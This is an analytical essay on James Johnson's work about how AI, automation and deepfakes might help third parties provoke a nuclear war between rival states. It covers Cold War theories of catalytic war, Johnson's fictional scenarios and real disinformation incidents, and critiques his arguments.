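# James Johnson on AI and catalytic nuclear war

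## What is catalytic nuclear war, and why did Johnson return to the idea?

A catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. Similarly, the instigator hopes to escape unharmed while the two rivals destroy each other. Strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and many concluded that nobody could carry out such a plan. James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, returned to the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies give outsiders, especially terrorists, an easier way to provoke such a war than acquiring a nuclear weapon.

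### The Cold War idea

By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France had just tested its first. Strategists called the spread of these weapons to more countries the Nth country problem. They worried in part that one of the newcomers would deliberately start a war between the two superpowers. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, described the supposed motive in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. A country that ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world could move up two places by getting the top two to destroy each other.

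Arthur Burns had examined the possibility a year earlier in a twenty-page Princeton monograph, *The Rationale of Catalytic War*. According to the annotated bibliography in the same issue of Daedalus, he concluded that the powers could make such a war notably less likely by opening their warning systems to each other. An instigator would then struggle to carry out a "double deception", which presumably means fooling both sides at once. In another 1959 paper, Burns distinguished the capacity to trigger a war from full membership of the nuclear club. A state far too weak to fight a superpower might still be able to start a war between two of them.

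Johnson starts from Donald Kobe's definition in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). A third party attacks a nuclear power, which blames its rival and retaliates. The rival, which had nothing to do with the first attack, now has strong reason to strike back. Johnson points out that this escalation is partly self-sustaining, because a nuclear power needs some policy of retaliation to deter anyone, and leaders who believe the rival has struck will turn to that policy.

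Novelists had already tried to imagine the sequence. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) retold the version in Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo responds by bombing Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling thought Shute had perhaps made the war too easy to start by including false alarms, misunderstandings, new nuclear powers and two large countries that were already planning a war.

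Kahn thought a different kind of catalytic war was more likely, in which a desperate country believes that only a larger war can solve its problem. India, losing a war to China, might try to get the United States to strike both China and Russia. Or China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell Moscow that it was going to attack the United States the next day, and that the Americans would hit Russia whether or not Russia joined in. The second plan would not require a disguise. *Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay in Time magazine, also used "catalytic" for a small power's nuclear strike that forces a bigger power to defend it. Johnson's subject is separate from the "catalytic" nuclear posture that political scientists now also discuss, in which a small nuclear state hopes to draw a patron into a crisis on its side.

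### Why many thought it unworkable

A government that set off a catalytic nuclear war would risk destroying its own country. Kahn found it hard to believe that any power could decide to do this and carry it out, and Johnson also cites Henry Kissinger's writing from the same year on this point. Only a government already convinced that it would escape the damage could expect to gain from such a war.

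Fred Iklé, who also worked on the Nth country problem at RAND, raised the risk of discovery in a 1960 article, *Nth Countries and Disarmament*. In Johnson's summary, even a small power that managed to hide its part in starting a global war would face the prospect of exposure, which would almost guarantee its ruin. This holds only if somebody survives with weapons left and learns the truth, but no cautious government could count on that not happening.

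Kahn gave more weight to another objection, that a third party would find it hard to start such a war. He expected both superpowers to adopt "slow reacting systems with a lot of stops in them", so an outsider's provocation would have to get past many checks before anyone ordered all-out war. He ranked catalytic war last among five ways a nuclear war might begin, below accident, brinkmanship, calculation and escalation. The ranking was his own estimate, made without data, and he allowed that a third party with enough capability might succeed if it tried hard enough.

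Schelling explained why having more time to decide helps prevent war. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, and he applied the same reasoning to mischief by a third party. A government whose weapons can survive a surprise attack has time to find out what happened. A rival that knows this has less reason to panic and can also wait. Schelling suggested that the superpowers might also reassure each other after such an event that neither was treating it as the start of a war. According to Johnson, better early warning and better communication between Washington and Moscow later did much to reduce a danger that was already remote.

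### Terrorists, and then no bomb at all

Governments are restrained by the fear of ruining their own country, but Johnson also considers a third party without that restraint, a terrorist group that cares little about risk and wants chaos. He draws on Robert Ayson's 2010 article *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack*, which had already applied the catalytic idea to terrorists. If a group set off a nuclear device in India or Pakistan during a crisis like the Kargil conflict of 1999 or the stand-off of 2019, leaders who already expected the worst of each other might suspect the rival state was involved. The group could falsely claim that the rival had approved the attack, and Johnson argues that no denial would be credible in that atmosphere. One possible way out, which he takes from Ayson, is for the wrongly accused state to strike the attackers itself, if it could identify them beyond doubt, to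 show that it had no part in the plot.

A terrorist group would still need a bomb, and Johnson concedes that experts consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists could steal the material and detonate a weapon. He cites al-Qaida's pursuit of nuclear weapons, but wanting a bomb is not the same as wanting to set two states at war with each other. He expressly leaves the motives of non-state groups aside and writes about the means open to them. His reply to the Cold War doubt about motive is therefore closer to an assumption than a finding, and it doesn't address cases in which the third party is a state whose own cities would be at risk.

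Johnson's definition does not require a bomb. It includes cases where the third party only simulates an attack, for instance by causing a false alert, and one or both rivals decide they must strike first. More broadly, it covers any process by which a third party uses its capabilities to intentionally draw nuclear-armed rivals into a war, or to increase the scope or intensity of a situation.

Johnson credits both halves of this idea to earlier writers, the simulated attack to Iklé and the wider formula to Kahn. Kahn had suggested a definition loose enough to make the First World War catalytic, with Serbia and Austria setting it off. But Kahn wrote of a nation that embroils larger nations, while Johnson writes of any third party, so a group with no territory, army or warhead qualifies if it has what he calls "the power to get others to hurt each other". This breadth makes the formula somewhat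 vague. Read literally, it would cover a rumour that makes a border skirmish worse, but only the cases that end in a nuclear exchange matter for Johnson's thesis.

### How a false alarm could start a war

A simulated attack works by changing what a state's leaders believe, and in a nuclear crisis much of their information comes through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The term covers the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the links among commanders, and the channels that carry a launch order. NC3 has to ensure that the weapons always fire on a proper order and never fire without one, and these two demands are in tension.

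A false warning is most dangerous when a state has a policy of launch on warning, which means launching once sensors report incoming missiles, before they can land and destroy its forces on the ground. Schelling explained in 1960 that leaders who act at once on a warning may start a war by mistake, while leaders who wait may lose the weapons they need to answer a real attack. Missiles on submarines or in hardened silos make the choice easier because their survival depends less on warning. During the Cold War, people put their faith in better warning systems, but these only partly protect against Johnson's version of catalytic war. Good sensors help leaders dismiss a false alarm, but the more leaders rely on sensors to decide quickly, the more an outsider gains by deceiving those sensors.

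A state pre-empts when it strikes first because it believes the other side is about to strike, even if no missiles have been reported in the air. (A preventive war is meant to head off a more general future threat.) Kahn described the danger that each side may decide to attack, without wanting war or thinking the other wants it, only because it fears the other is frightened enough to go first. A third party can exploit that fear by persuading one side that an attack is coming. Kahn doubted that this would often be enough, because he thought leaders in conscious control of events would rather accept the risks of waiting than do something that made war certain.

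### An accident, or a kind of its own?

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses the threshold knowingly, perhaps to gain an advantage, send a signal or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, one side takes a step it thinks is harmless, but the other believes a serious threshold has been crossed. For example, a nervous rival might mistake a routine troop movement for preparation to attack. Accidental escalation results from error, malfunction or unauthorised action. Johnson describes an accidental nuclear war as one that starts without the states involved making a deliberate and properly informed decision to use nuclear weapons.

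Johnson has classified catalytic war in two different ways. In his article on catalytic war, he treats it as a form of accidental escalation. But in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) lists inadvertent, catalytic and accidental escalation as three kinds of unintentional escalation. He reasonably warns in both articles that the categories overlap. The second article's example of catalytic escalation is also confusing. It is a false-flag operation, an attack disguised as someone else's work, in which the third party sets off the escalation "accidentally". It is hard to see what makes this case catalytic without an outsider who intends to make the rivals fight.

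It is easier to tell whether a catalytic war is deliberate if one considers each party's decision separately. Suppose that an outsider, hoping to start a war, tricks state B into believing that state C is about to attack, and B fires first. B's leaders gave their order on purpose, but on false information, and they would have held back had they known the truth. C's leaders then respond to a real attack, correctly identifying B as the attacker but misunderstanding its motive. The war is therefore deliberate for the outsider, which does none of the fighting, but unintended for B and C.

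The label also has practical consequences. Johnson observes that states cannot deter accidental escalation in the traditional sense, because no decision-maker chose to escalate. This applies to B and C, and is a reason for them to have safeguards in their own systems and more time to check a warning. But the instigator did choose to escalate, and a credible threat of exposure and punishment might restrain it if it has something it fears losing. Iklé's old objection rested on that possibility.

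### Johnson's publications and posts

Before the catalytic article, Johnson held a postdoctoral fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. The center's *James Johnson Articles* page lists his earlier pieces on drone swarms, on AI and cyber weapons, and on AI in nuclear warfare. He was an assistant professor at Dublin City University when he published the catalytic article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, and he deposited the text in the university's repository on 25 January 2021. By 15 October 2021, when Cambridge University Press put his article on inadvertent escalation online, he had moved to the Department of Politics and International Relations at the University of Aberdeen. Oxford University Press published his book *AI and the Bomb* in 2023. Aberdeen's announcement, *Dr James Johnson publishes new book AI and the Bomb*, opens with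 the question of whether AI will make accidental nuclear war more likely.

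## How does Johnson think AI makes such a war more likely?

Johnson mainly argues that AI could help a third party mislead leaders during a crisis. His 2021 article on catalytic war names four conditions that could help turn a crisis into a nuclear war: information complexity, greater automation of NC3, disinformation, and the growing number of nuclear rivalries. He expects AI to amplify these conditions and the conditions to reinforce one another. For example, militaries are already developing AI to cope with information overload, but an outsider might deceive the systems that commanders come to rely on.

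### Information complexity

NC3 now gathers far more data from satellites, drones, radars and public sources such as commercial imagery. AI can find patterns in it that people would miss. But Johnson points out that the new technology also adds many more data streams of uneven quality, and officials cannot judge how far to trust a report if they cannot check where it came from. The US Air Force describes the problem with four Vs: the volume of data, its velocity (how fast it arrives), the variety of its formats, and its veracity, since much of it is noise.

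Johnson sees several ways AI could lead to escalation. Anyone who tampers with the data leaders depend on also damages their decisions. Leaders who think they know less than their rival may give up their usual caution and strike first. Complicated systems also fail in ways their designers did not expect, and safety features can themselves cause accidents. More reports come in when tension is high, which makes analysts more likely to see a hostile pattern in unrelated events.

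In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson discusses both having too much information and the fear of knowing too little, without explaining how they fit together. Both problems can exist at once, since a general may have thousands of images of a rival's launchers and still not know what the rival intends to do with them.

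### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), Johnson draws on psychological research to explain how it develops. People distrust a new system at first but rely on it more as it proves reliable, and they may keep doing so despite evidence that it has made a mistake. Keeping a person in the loop does not solve the problem, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do in a group. Johnson worries that officers will treat a system that can beat them at war games as an authority and follow its advice blindly.

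Experience might weaken the bias instead. Johnson mentions in a footnote that people who had training on automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) thinks the bias may become less likely as militaries learn more about AI. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger in a nuclear warning centre. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so crews have good reason to doubt the next one, unless AI removes most of the false alarms and so makes the rest more believable.

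Making a warning system more sensitive means it misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. (Johnson mixes up the statistical labels for these errors in the catalytic article, but this doesn't affect his point.) According to Johnson, Chinese planners fear a disarming American strike and so worry more about missing an attack, while the United States generally worries more about false alarms. A third party simulating an attack would presumably be more likely to succeed against a more sensitive system.

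Johnson expects states to automate most if they doubt their forces could survive a first strike, and his examples are North Korea and perhaps China. He also thinks authoritarian rulers who fear a coup may like automation because it requires fewer people, and that democracies will be more reluctant. He offers little direct evidence for the claim about regimes, and notes that open sources showed no clear sign of China using AI in its NC3 or planning to. The claim about vulnerable forces has more support, as Horowitz also concludes that states with more confidence in their ability to strike back are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

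A government might even automate on purpose, to convince its rival that any attack would bring retaliation. Johnson thinks this would backfire, because the government could not easily prove before a crisis that it had automated. He borrows Kahn's image of a game of chicken, in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

### How many minutes?

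Short decision times make automation more tempting and mistakes harder to catch. In his article on catalytic war, Johnson writes that operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, have less than three minutes to assess a warning and decide whether to authorise a nuclear response. He is wrong about who decides, because NORAD informs the President, who alone can order a launch, as the National Park Service explains in *Countdown to Doomsday*, its account of Minuteman missiles. In his earlier article on delegating decisions, Johnson gave the same figure only for assessing and confirming the warning.

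Both articles cite *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), a timeline that the James Martin Center made for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that did not verify it. In the introduction to a later version, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the center, writes that the President has a similar amount of time, two to three minutes at best, to weigh the options. The missiles take about thirty minutes to arrive, but most of that time is spent confirming that an attack is under way and launching the American missiles before they are hit.

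Lewis calculates in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* that warning and presidential decision together can take at most 18 to 28 minutes. He subtracts the time US forces need to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones. The time pressure is real, but both the warning crews and the President would have to believe a false signal. The pressure also comes mostly from the speed of missiles, which AI does not change. Johnson expects neighbours such as India and Pakistan to face even more pressure.

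### Linked failures

Johnson accepts that modern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have so many backups that a single fault is unlikely to cause a war. He worries more about several failures at once, when a malfunction in one system sets off alarms in others and tired operators trust the machines too much. It would then be hard to tell which of several explanations for the alarms was right.

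A third party could exploit this confusion by launching cyberattacks on both rivals and convincing each that the other was responsible, because it is difficult to work out who carried out a cyberattack. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack", citing the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin. It resembles the double deception that Burns described in 1959, but the outsider would not need to fire a weapon at either side.

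### Disinformation

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Johnson expected even amateurs to make convincing ones cheaply with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another judges whether they look real. Suppose a third party releases a deepfake of a general giving a false order. It spreads faster than anyone can check it, the public demands a response, and leaders have to act before they know where it came from. Johnson expected detection to lag behind, and quoted the computer scientist Hany Farid's estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as many people worked on manipulating content as on detecting the manipulation.

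Even a fake that experts can easily debunk may do harm. Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept fakes because they fit existing beliefs rather than because people are gullible. But this research is better evidence about the public than about governments, which have intelligence services and can contact the rival directly. Johnson therefore has to explain how a fake would influence a government's decision to go to war.

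In his article on delegating decisions, Johnson suggests some ways that actors without nuclear weapons could put pressure on nuclear states. False posts about missile movements might influence early-warning staff's assessments. A flood of false messages might disrupt contact between commanders and political leaders, or between rivals trying to calm a crisis. Even a deception that the victim discovers could make matters worse, if the scare leads both militaries to raise their alert levels and automate further. The software for such campaigns is often cheap or free.

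### More nuclear rivalries

During the Cold War, strategists worried mostly about one pair of nuclear-armed rivals. Johnson lists several pairs today, matching the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and perhaps China. He follows the political scientist Kenneth Waltz in arguing that uncertainty grows with the number of actors. Many of the newer rivals have weaker arrangements for calming a crisis than Washington and Moscow developed, and they are less open about when they would use nuclear weapons. Their leaders would also face pressure at home to blame someone quickly after a terrorist attack or a cyberattack.

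This gives a third party more crises to exploit. AI did not create these rivalries, but it matters here because each state will adopt the technology differently and may misjudge how its rivals use it. Johnson omitted the fourth condition from the shorter Modern War Institute version, which lists three "features of the digital age".

### Why leaders might believe a false alarm

Johnson uses psychology to explain why leaders might believe a deception. He relies on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. A leader with only a few minutes and too much information will rely on System 1. People also tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already think, and give too much weight to vivid or recent events. In a crisis, even a rival's routine activity may look threatening, especially if an early-warning alert has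 just arrived.

Some of the biases Johnson describes could make war less likely. He also reports that people accept information that lets them avoid unpleasant choices, and that they treat unlikely events as almost impossible. Both habits would encourage a leader faced with launching nuclear weapons to believe that an alarm is false. A leader who has long assumed that the rival would never attack would also read ambiguous evidence as confirming that belief. The psychology therefore supports Johnson's case mainly where leaders already think an attack is likely. Johnson fairly acknowledges that general research on bias cannot settle the matter, and calls for wargames to test how far his four conditions affect decisions to escalate.

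### Escalation without a third party

Outsiders play a much smaller part in Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation, which also came out in 2021. He takes its framework from the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three main causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the fog of war, and offensive military doctrine. Johnson asks how AI might affect each.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Nuclear-armed states value their nuclear forces highly, so a rival's conventional weapons may alarm them even if the rival wants those weapons only for defence. AI adds to the alarm because it could help find and track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Johnson argues that the dilemma depends less on whether such weapons could really destroy a nuclear force than on whether the other side thinks they could.

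The fog of war, the confusion that surrounds any conflict, makes it harder for leaders to control their own forces and to tell attack from defence, and makes them more afraid of a surprise attack. Johnson expects the speed of operations, information overload and disinformation to put more strain on decision-makers, even though better data processing ought to reduce the confusion.

Offensive doctrine gives armed forces a plan for acting on these fears. They often prefer to attack, and their plans may call for early strikes on the enemy's command systems. Johnson gives the example of a war between the United States and China, which mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces. American commanders might think they were fighting a conventional campaign, while Chinese leaders might see the start of an attempt to disarm them and feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Johnson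 also cites a finding from prospect theory, the study of how people weigh gains and losses, that leaders take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

In this sequence, both sides react to real weapons and misunderstand each other's intentions, without anyone having to deceive them. A catalytic war also needs an outsider who wants the rivals to fight, can provoke them and stays hidden long enough. The route without an outsider therefore requires fewer conditions, although it usually starts from a conventional war or a serious crisis. Both fictional scenarios in Johnson's more recent policy note, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), follow this route, with AI systems on each side misreading the other side's moves.

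The two arguments combine when a third party exploits fears that the rivals already have. In the inadvertent escalation article, Johnson describes an outsider who spreads false reports during a crisis, such as reports of a nuclear detonation or of missiles leaving their base. If a state already suspects, because of its rival's forces and plans, that the rival intends to destroy its nuclear weapons, it has reason to believe such a report and to act quickly.

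### What the book adds

*AI and the Bomb* develops the security dilemma further. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, Johnson describes an "AI-security dilemma" with three new features:

- Breakthroughs in AI may come extremely fast, so states would rather move first than risk being second.
- Civilians may hold capabilities with a hidden offensive use, such as the data from commercial satellites, and a rival may misread peaceful technology as a threat.
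- Companies and markets drive much of the development, so states have to worry about what private firms do as well as what other governments do.

The second and third features are also relevant to catalytic war, though they are not an example of it. If powerful tools are in private hands, more outsiders can get them, and a government will find it harder to prove that it was not behind an attack.

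The contents page of Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* lists a chapter on whether catalytic war is the new "Nth country problem" of the digital age. According to the review in Arms Control Today, Johnson extends the Cold War concern to states and groups that have AI but no nuclear weapons, and could use it to turn other countries' arsenals against each other. The review quotes the book as saying that such a chain of events is "fast becoming a more plausible scenario". Almost the same sentence appears in the earlier Modern War Institute article, so the book seems to repeat that work on this central claim.

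### How much of the danger comes from AI?

In the catalytic article, Johnson attributes war to "politics and the breakdown of human bargaining", not to technology alone. He describes AI, drones and deepfakes as tools that worsen an escalation that human choices determine. This position is sensible, but it makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

For a catalytic nuclear war to happen, two rivals must be in a crisis, a third party must try to deceive them, the deception must work, and leaders must respond with nuclear weapons. The probability of such a war is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it. AI mostly affects the second and third steps, by making attempts easier and fakes more convincing, though automation could also affect the last. If AI made a successful deception ten times as likely and changed nothing else, the risk of war would also be ten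 times as high, but it could still be tiny if leaders almost never launch on such evidence. Johnson says an assessment must consider both whether a third party can carry out the attack and whether the falsehood would lead to escalation, but he doesn't estimate how likely either is.

Some of his four conditions would be dangerous even without AI. India and Pakistan would still be rivals, missiles would still arrive in minutes, and people would still spread false reports. Johnson also uses the term broadly. According to Arms Control Today, "AI" in the book is shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, satellite navigation and 3D printing. Automation of NC3 was partly a forecast when Johnson wrote. He stated in the inadvertent escalation article that no state had yet integrated AI into its nuclear targeting, command or launch systems.

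Johnson's most specific claim about AI is that it will reduce the skill an attacker needs. He admits in the catalytic article that an attack on NC3 would be beyond less sophisticated groups, because it requires detailed knowledge of the systems and much preparation. He expects AI to help mainly by letting outsiders distort the information around a decision instead of breaking into the systems. If he is right, AI increases the number of actors who could try to provoke a nuclear war, even if the rivals' politics still determine whether they succeed.

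AI could also help prevent such a war. In the inadvertent escalation article, Johnson writes that it might make early warning more accurate, reduce false alarms and find weaknesses in cyber defences before an attacker does. In the article on delegating decisions, he adds that it could relieve tired operators of repetitive tasks and, by improving the flow of information, give commanders more time to decide, although he usually warns that AI will shorten decision times. According to NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, he ended a seminar on the book by urging people to pay attention to these benefits.

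He still expects AI to add more danger than it removes, for reasons he gives mostly in the article on delegating decisions. Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system almost entirely on simulations. Machines may be poor at recognising when an adversary wants to back down. Competition may push militaries to adopt AI before they have tested it properly. Attackers can use AI too, and it will probably give them an advantage over defenders in the near future. Operators may be unable to explain a machine's conclusion in time to question it.

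These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Johnson concedes in the catalytic article that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the destabilising factors and on how both sides perceive them. The balance may also differ between countries. In the inadvertent escalation article, he argues that AI-assisted warning could be especially stabilising for states without the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. But he also expects some of those states, such as North Korea, to automate with the least concern for the risks.

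## What happens in Johnson's scenarios, and what could interrupt them?

Johnson illustrates his argument in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* with four short fictional scenarios. All four assume that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis or a period of tension, that one side knows things the other does not, and that the outsider's operation is technically feasible now or will be soon.

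The first assumption matters most because leaders in a crisis already expect the worst of each other. Johnson's scenarios also depend on an outsider who wants a nuclear war. He admits in his notes that this requires further assumptions, since starting one would be a "sub-rational act".

### A cyberattack that each side blames on the other

A non-state group carries out a deceptive cyber operation against two rival states, B and C. Neither government traces it to the group, and each blames the other. B's leaders conclude that C is about to attack, so they attack first, and C sees this as unprovoked aggression.

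The weakest point is B's conclusion that an attack is imminent. Johnson explains that B might blame C because leaders in a crisis take less care over attribution. But states regularly hack each other without going to war, and blaming C for a cyberattack is very different from believing that C is about to launch its missiles.

Johnson partly filled this gap the following year in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), which sets a similar story during a conflict in the South China Sea. An outsider attacks both American and Chinese early-warning satellites. The United States raises its nuclear alert level and hacks China's conventional command network, but accidentally disables part of the nuclear one too. China's leaders fear that they are about to lose control of their weapons, so they delegate some launch authority to AI-powered systems, then fire nuclear missiles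 at US bases on Guam. Their fear is easier to understand in this version because the Americans really have attacked them. But the outsider only begins the sequence, and an American mistake does more to bring about the nuclear strike.

### False reports of missile launchers

In the next scenario, an outsider floods social media and open-source platforms with fake satellite images and location data that seem to show C's mobile nuclear launchers moving suspiciously. B cannot tell whether the reports are true, comes under public pressure to respond, and escalates. In the shorter Modern War Institute version, the pressure comes from B's military commanders, and B launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

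Johnson's title for this scenario describes an attack on early-warning systems, but the outsider never interferes with them. B's own satellites and radars still work, so the scenario requires that they fail to confirm or refute the report. Even a true report would be ambiguous, because states move launchers to protect them as well as to prepare for an attack.

Johnson says the sequence could stop if detection software exposed the fake or if C reassured B through diplomatic channels. He concedes in a note that an outsider could plant such a story fairly easily but have little chance of causing escalation, for example because the source lacks credibility or the timing is poor.

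### A proxy's drone swarm

In one of Johnson's scenarios, an insurgent group working for C sends a swarm of small autonomous drones over B's territory to gather intelligence. B assumes that no terrorist group could have such technology without a state's help, so it blames C. It fears that the drones are preparing the way for an attack, and this fear gives it a reason to strike first. Johnson also imagines B attacking the swarm, which would force C to accept the loss or escalate.

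This scenario is probably not catalytic. The group serves one of the two rivals, and Johnson does not say that the group wants them to fight. B is right that C sponsors the group and may be wrong only about C's intentions, which makes this a case of inadvertent escalation. It would be catalytic if the group used the drones to provoke a war that C did not want. Johnson left the scenario out of the Modern War Institute version.

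The scenario depends on B treating surveillance as the start of an attack. B's reason for blaming C may also weaken, since experts Johnson cites expect that within two decades terrorists and insurgents will be able to field autonomous drones without a state sponsor.

### A leaked deepfake

In the last scenario, an outside state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of C's commanders planning a first strike on B. The hackers leak it into B's AI-assisted intelligence systems. B escalates, and C quickly escalates in turn because it fears that B will destroy C's leadership.

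The scenario depends on B accepting the video without confirmation. An intelligence service would normally ask where the video came from and check whether C's forces were preparing for war. Johnson acknowledges that B might detect the deception, or that restraint on either side might prevent the war. Because the instigator here is a state, Iklé's old objection also applies: a government that hires hackers to start a nuclear war risks ruin if anyone finds out.

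Johnson is vague about the final step in all four scenarios. He writes that a state "escalates" or attacks pre-emptively, but doesn't say when the fighting becomes nuclear. A conventional attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely dangerous, but both governments would still have decisions to make before a nuclear war began.

### A worked example

Invented numbers show why Johnson wants assessments to cover escalation as well as the attack itself. Suppose that:

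- the chance of an acute crisis between two nuclear rivals in a given year is 0.1;
- the chance that an outsider mounts a convincing deception during the crisis is 0.5;
- the chance that leaders believe it is 0.2;
- the chance that they then respond with a nuclear strike is 0.01.

The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Over fifty years it would be about 1 in 200.

If AI doubled the chance of a convincing deception, that chance would reach its maximum of 1, and the risk would double to 2 in 10,000. If shorter decision times or a policy of launch on warning raised the last of the four numbers from 0.01 to 0.1, the risk would rise tenfold to 1 in 1,000. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the risk, but the last one has far more room to rise because it starts so low.

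The numbers may also rise together. In the Modern War Institute version, Johnson describes a propaganda campaign that follows a terrorist attack. The same group could be behind both, in which case it would have created the crisis as well as exploited it.

Johnson gives no probabilities in his 2022 article, because he considers such estimates too crude for events this complex. That is a fair reason not to make a precise forecast, but without even a rough idea of how often deceived leaders would use nuclear weapons, it is hard to know how much to worry if deception becomes easier.

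### The real incidents

Johnson supports his scenarios with real cases. Four of the cases below come from his article on catalytic nuclear war. In a Modern War Institute essay on inadvertent escalation, he discusses the Hawaii alert and the role of disinformation in the 2019 crisis.

| Incident | Was an outsider responsible? | Did AI play a part? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: false reports of a chemical explosion in Louisiana | Yes. The journalist Adrian Chen linked the hoax to a Russian propaganda company | No sign of it | Local officials and the plant's owner denied the reports |
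| 2016: false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack | Yes, a fake news site | No sign of it | Israel's defence ministry denied the story |
| 2017: fake evacuation orders to Americans in South Korea | Sender unknown | No sign of it | US forces quickly exposed the fake |
| 2017: false story that a US B-52 had dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania | Unclear. It spread on Russian social media | Johnson says so, but this is doubtful | Researchers debunked it |
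| 2018: false missile alert in Hawaii | No, a state employee sent it | No | Officials corrected it after 38 minutes |
| 2019: India-Pakistan crisis | Yes, a militant group based in Pakistan | No sign that it affected the decisions | After air strikes by both sides, Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot |

The 2016 case is closest to Johnson's argument. Pakistan's defence minister believed the false story and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, so a senior official can fall for a crude fake. But the two countries were not in a military crisis, and the exchange went no further than words.

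Only the 2019 crisis led to fighting. It began when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Johnson argues that disinformation spread by terrorists inflamed Indian opinion and led to military retaliation. However, India was responding to a real bombing, which Jaish-e-Mohammed openly claimed. The crisis is good evidence that a third party can provoke fighting between two nuclear-armed states, but Jaish-e-Mohammed didn't need AI or a false flag to do so.

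The Hawaii alert was an accident during a drill. Johnson suggests that North Korea might imitate it to cause confusion in the United States. North Korea would then be deceiving its own opponent, so the false alert would not be catalytic unless a third party were behind it.

Johnson retells two of the incidents loosely. In the catalytic article, he writes that South Korean counterintelligence officials received the fake evacuation orders. According to the headline of the Washington Post report he cites, American families received them and counterintelligence became involved afterwards. His 2022 article corrects this and adds that the message was quickly debunked. He also calls the Lithuanian story a deepfake, but the researchers he cites labelled it "fake news" in June 2017, months before the word "deepfake" came into use. The clearest use of AI among his examples is a 2019 theft in which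 criminals used voice-mimicking software.

These cases show that outsiders could spread alarming falsehoods with few resources even before modern AI. They offer much less evidence about the final step in the worked example, because a false report alone did not lead a government to use force in any of them.

### Why Johnson uses fiction

Nobody has data on nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states, so Johnson uses "future counterfactuals", a concept he takes from the political scientist Steven Weber. In his 2022 article, Johnson argues that officials plan around an "official future" in which deterrence keeps working and leaders stay in control. Hindsight reinforces this confidence by making past events seem inevitable. A plausible story can make planners consider other outcomes, and Johnson judges it more by whether it changes their perceptions than by whether it comes true.

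Johnson tries to separate such stories from idle speculation with criteria adapted from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. Under these criteria, an author should specify the cause and the outcome, connect them in ways that fit known facts and established theory, and make claims that evidence could contradict. He also prefers short chains of events, because events could go differently at each additional step.

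By this last standard, Johnson's Guam scenario is weak. It requires a successful deception, an American cyberattack, an accident inside China's nuclear network, a decision to delegate launch authority, and then a nuclear strike. Johnson concludes that the scenario supports his hypothesis that emerging technology makes escalation more likely, but he chose how it ends, so the ending isn't evidence. He also observes that vivid detail makes people think an event is more probable. He wants to use this effect to broaden planners' thinking, but it could just as easily mislead them.

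Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, is more cautious, writing that his scenarios illustrate and test assumptions rather than predict or prove anything. He also warns that the hypotheses in scenarios are often impossible to falsify, and that scenario writers are prone to groupthink and may treat new technology as if it were magic. Scenarios cannot show how likely a war is, but they are still useful for finding the points at which a government could stop it.

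### Wars that need no outsider

Johnson's most dramatic scenarios are not about catalytic war. According to Arms Control Today, *AI and the Bomb* opens with a "flash war" between the United States and China in June 2025. It lasts less than two hours and kills millions of people, and afterwards nobody can explain exactly what happened.

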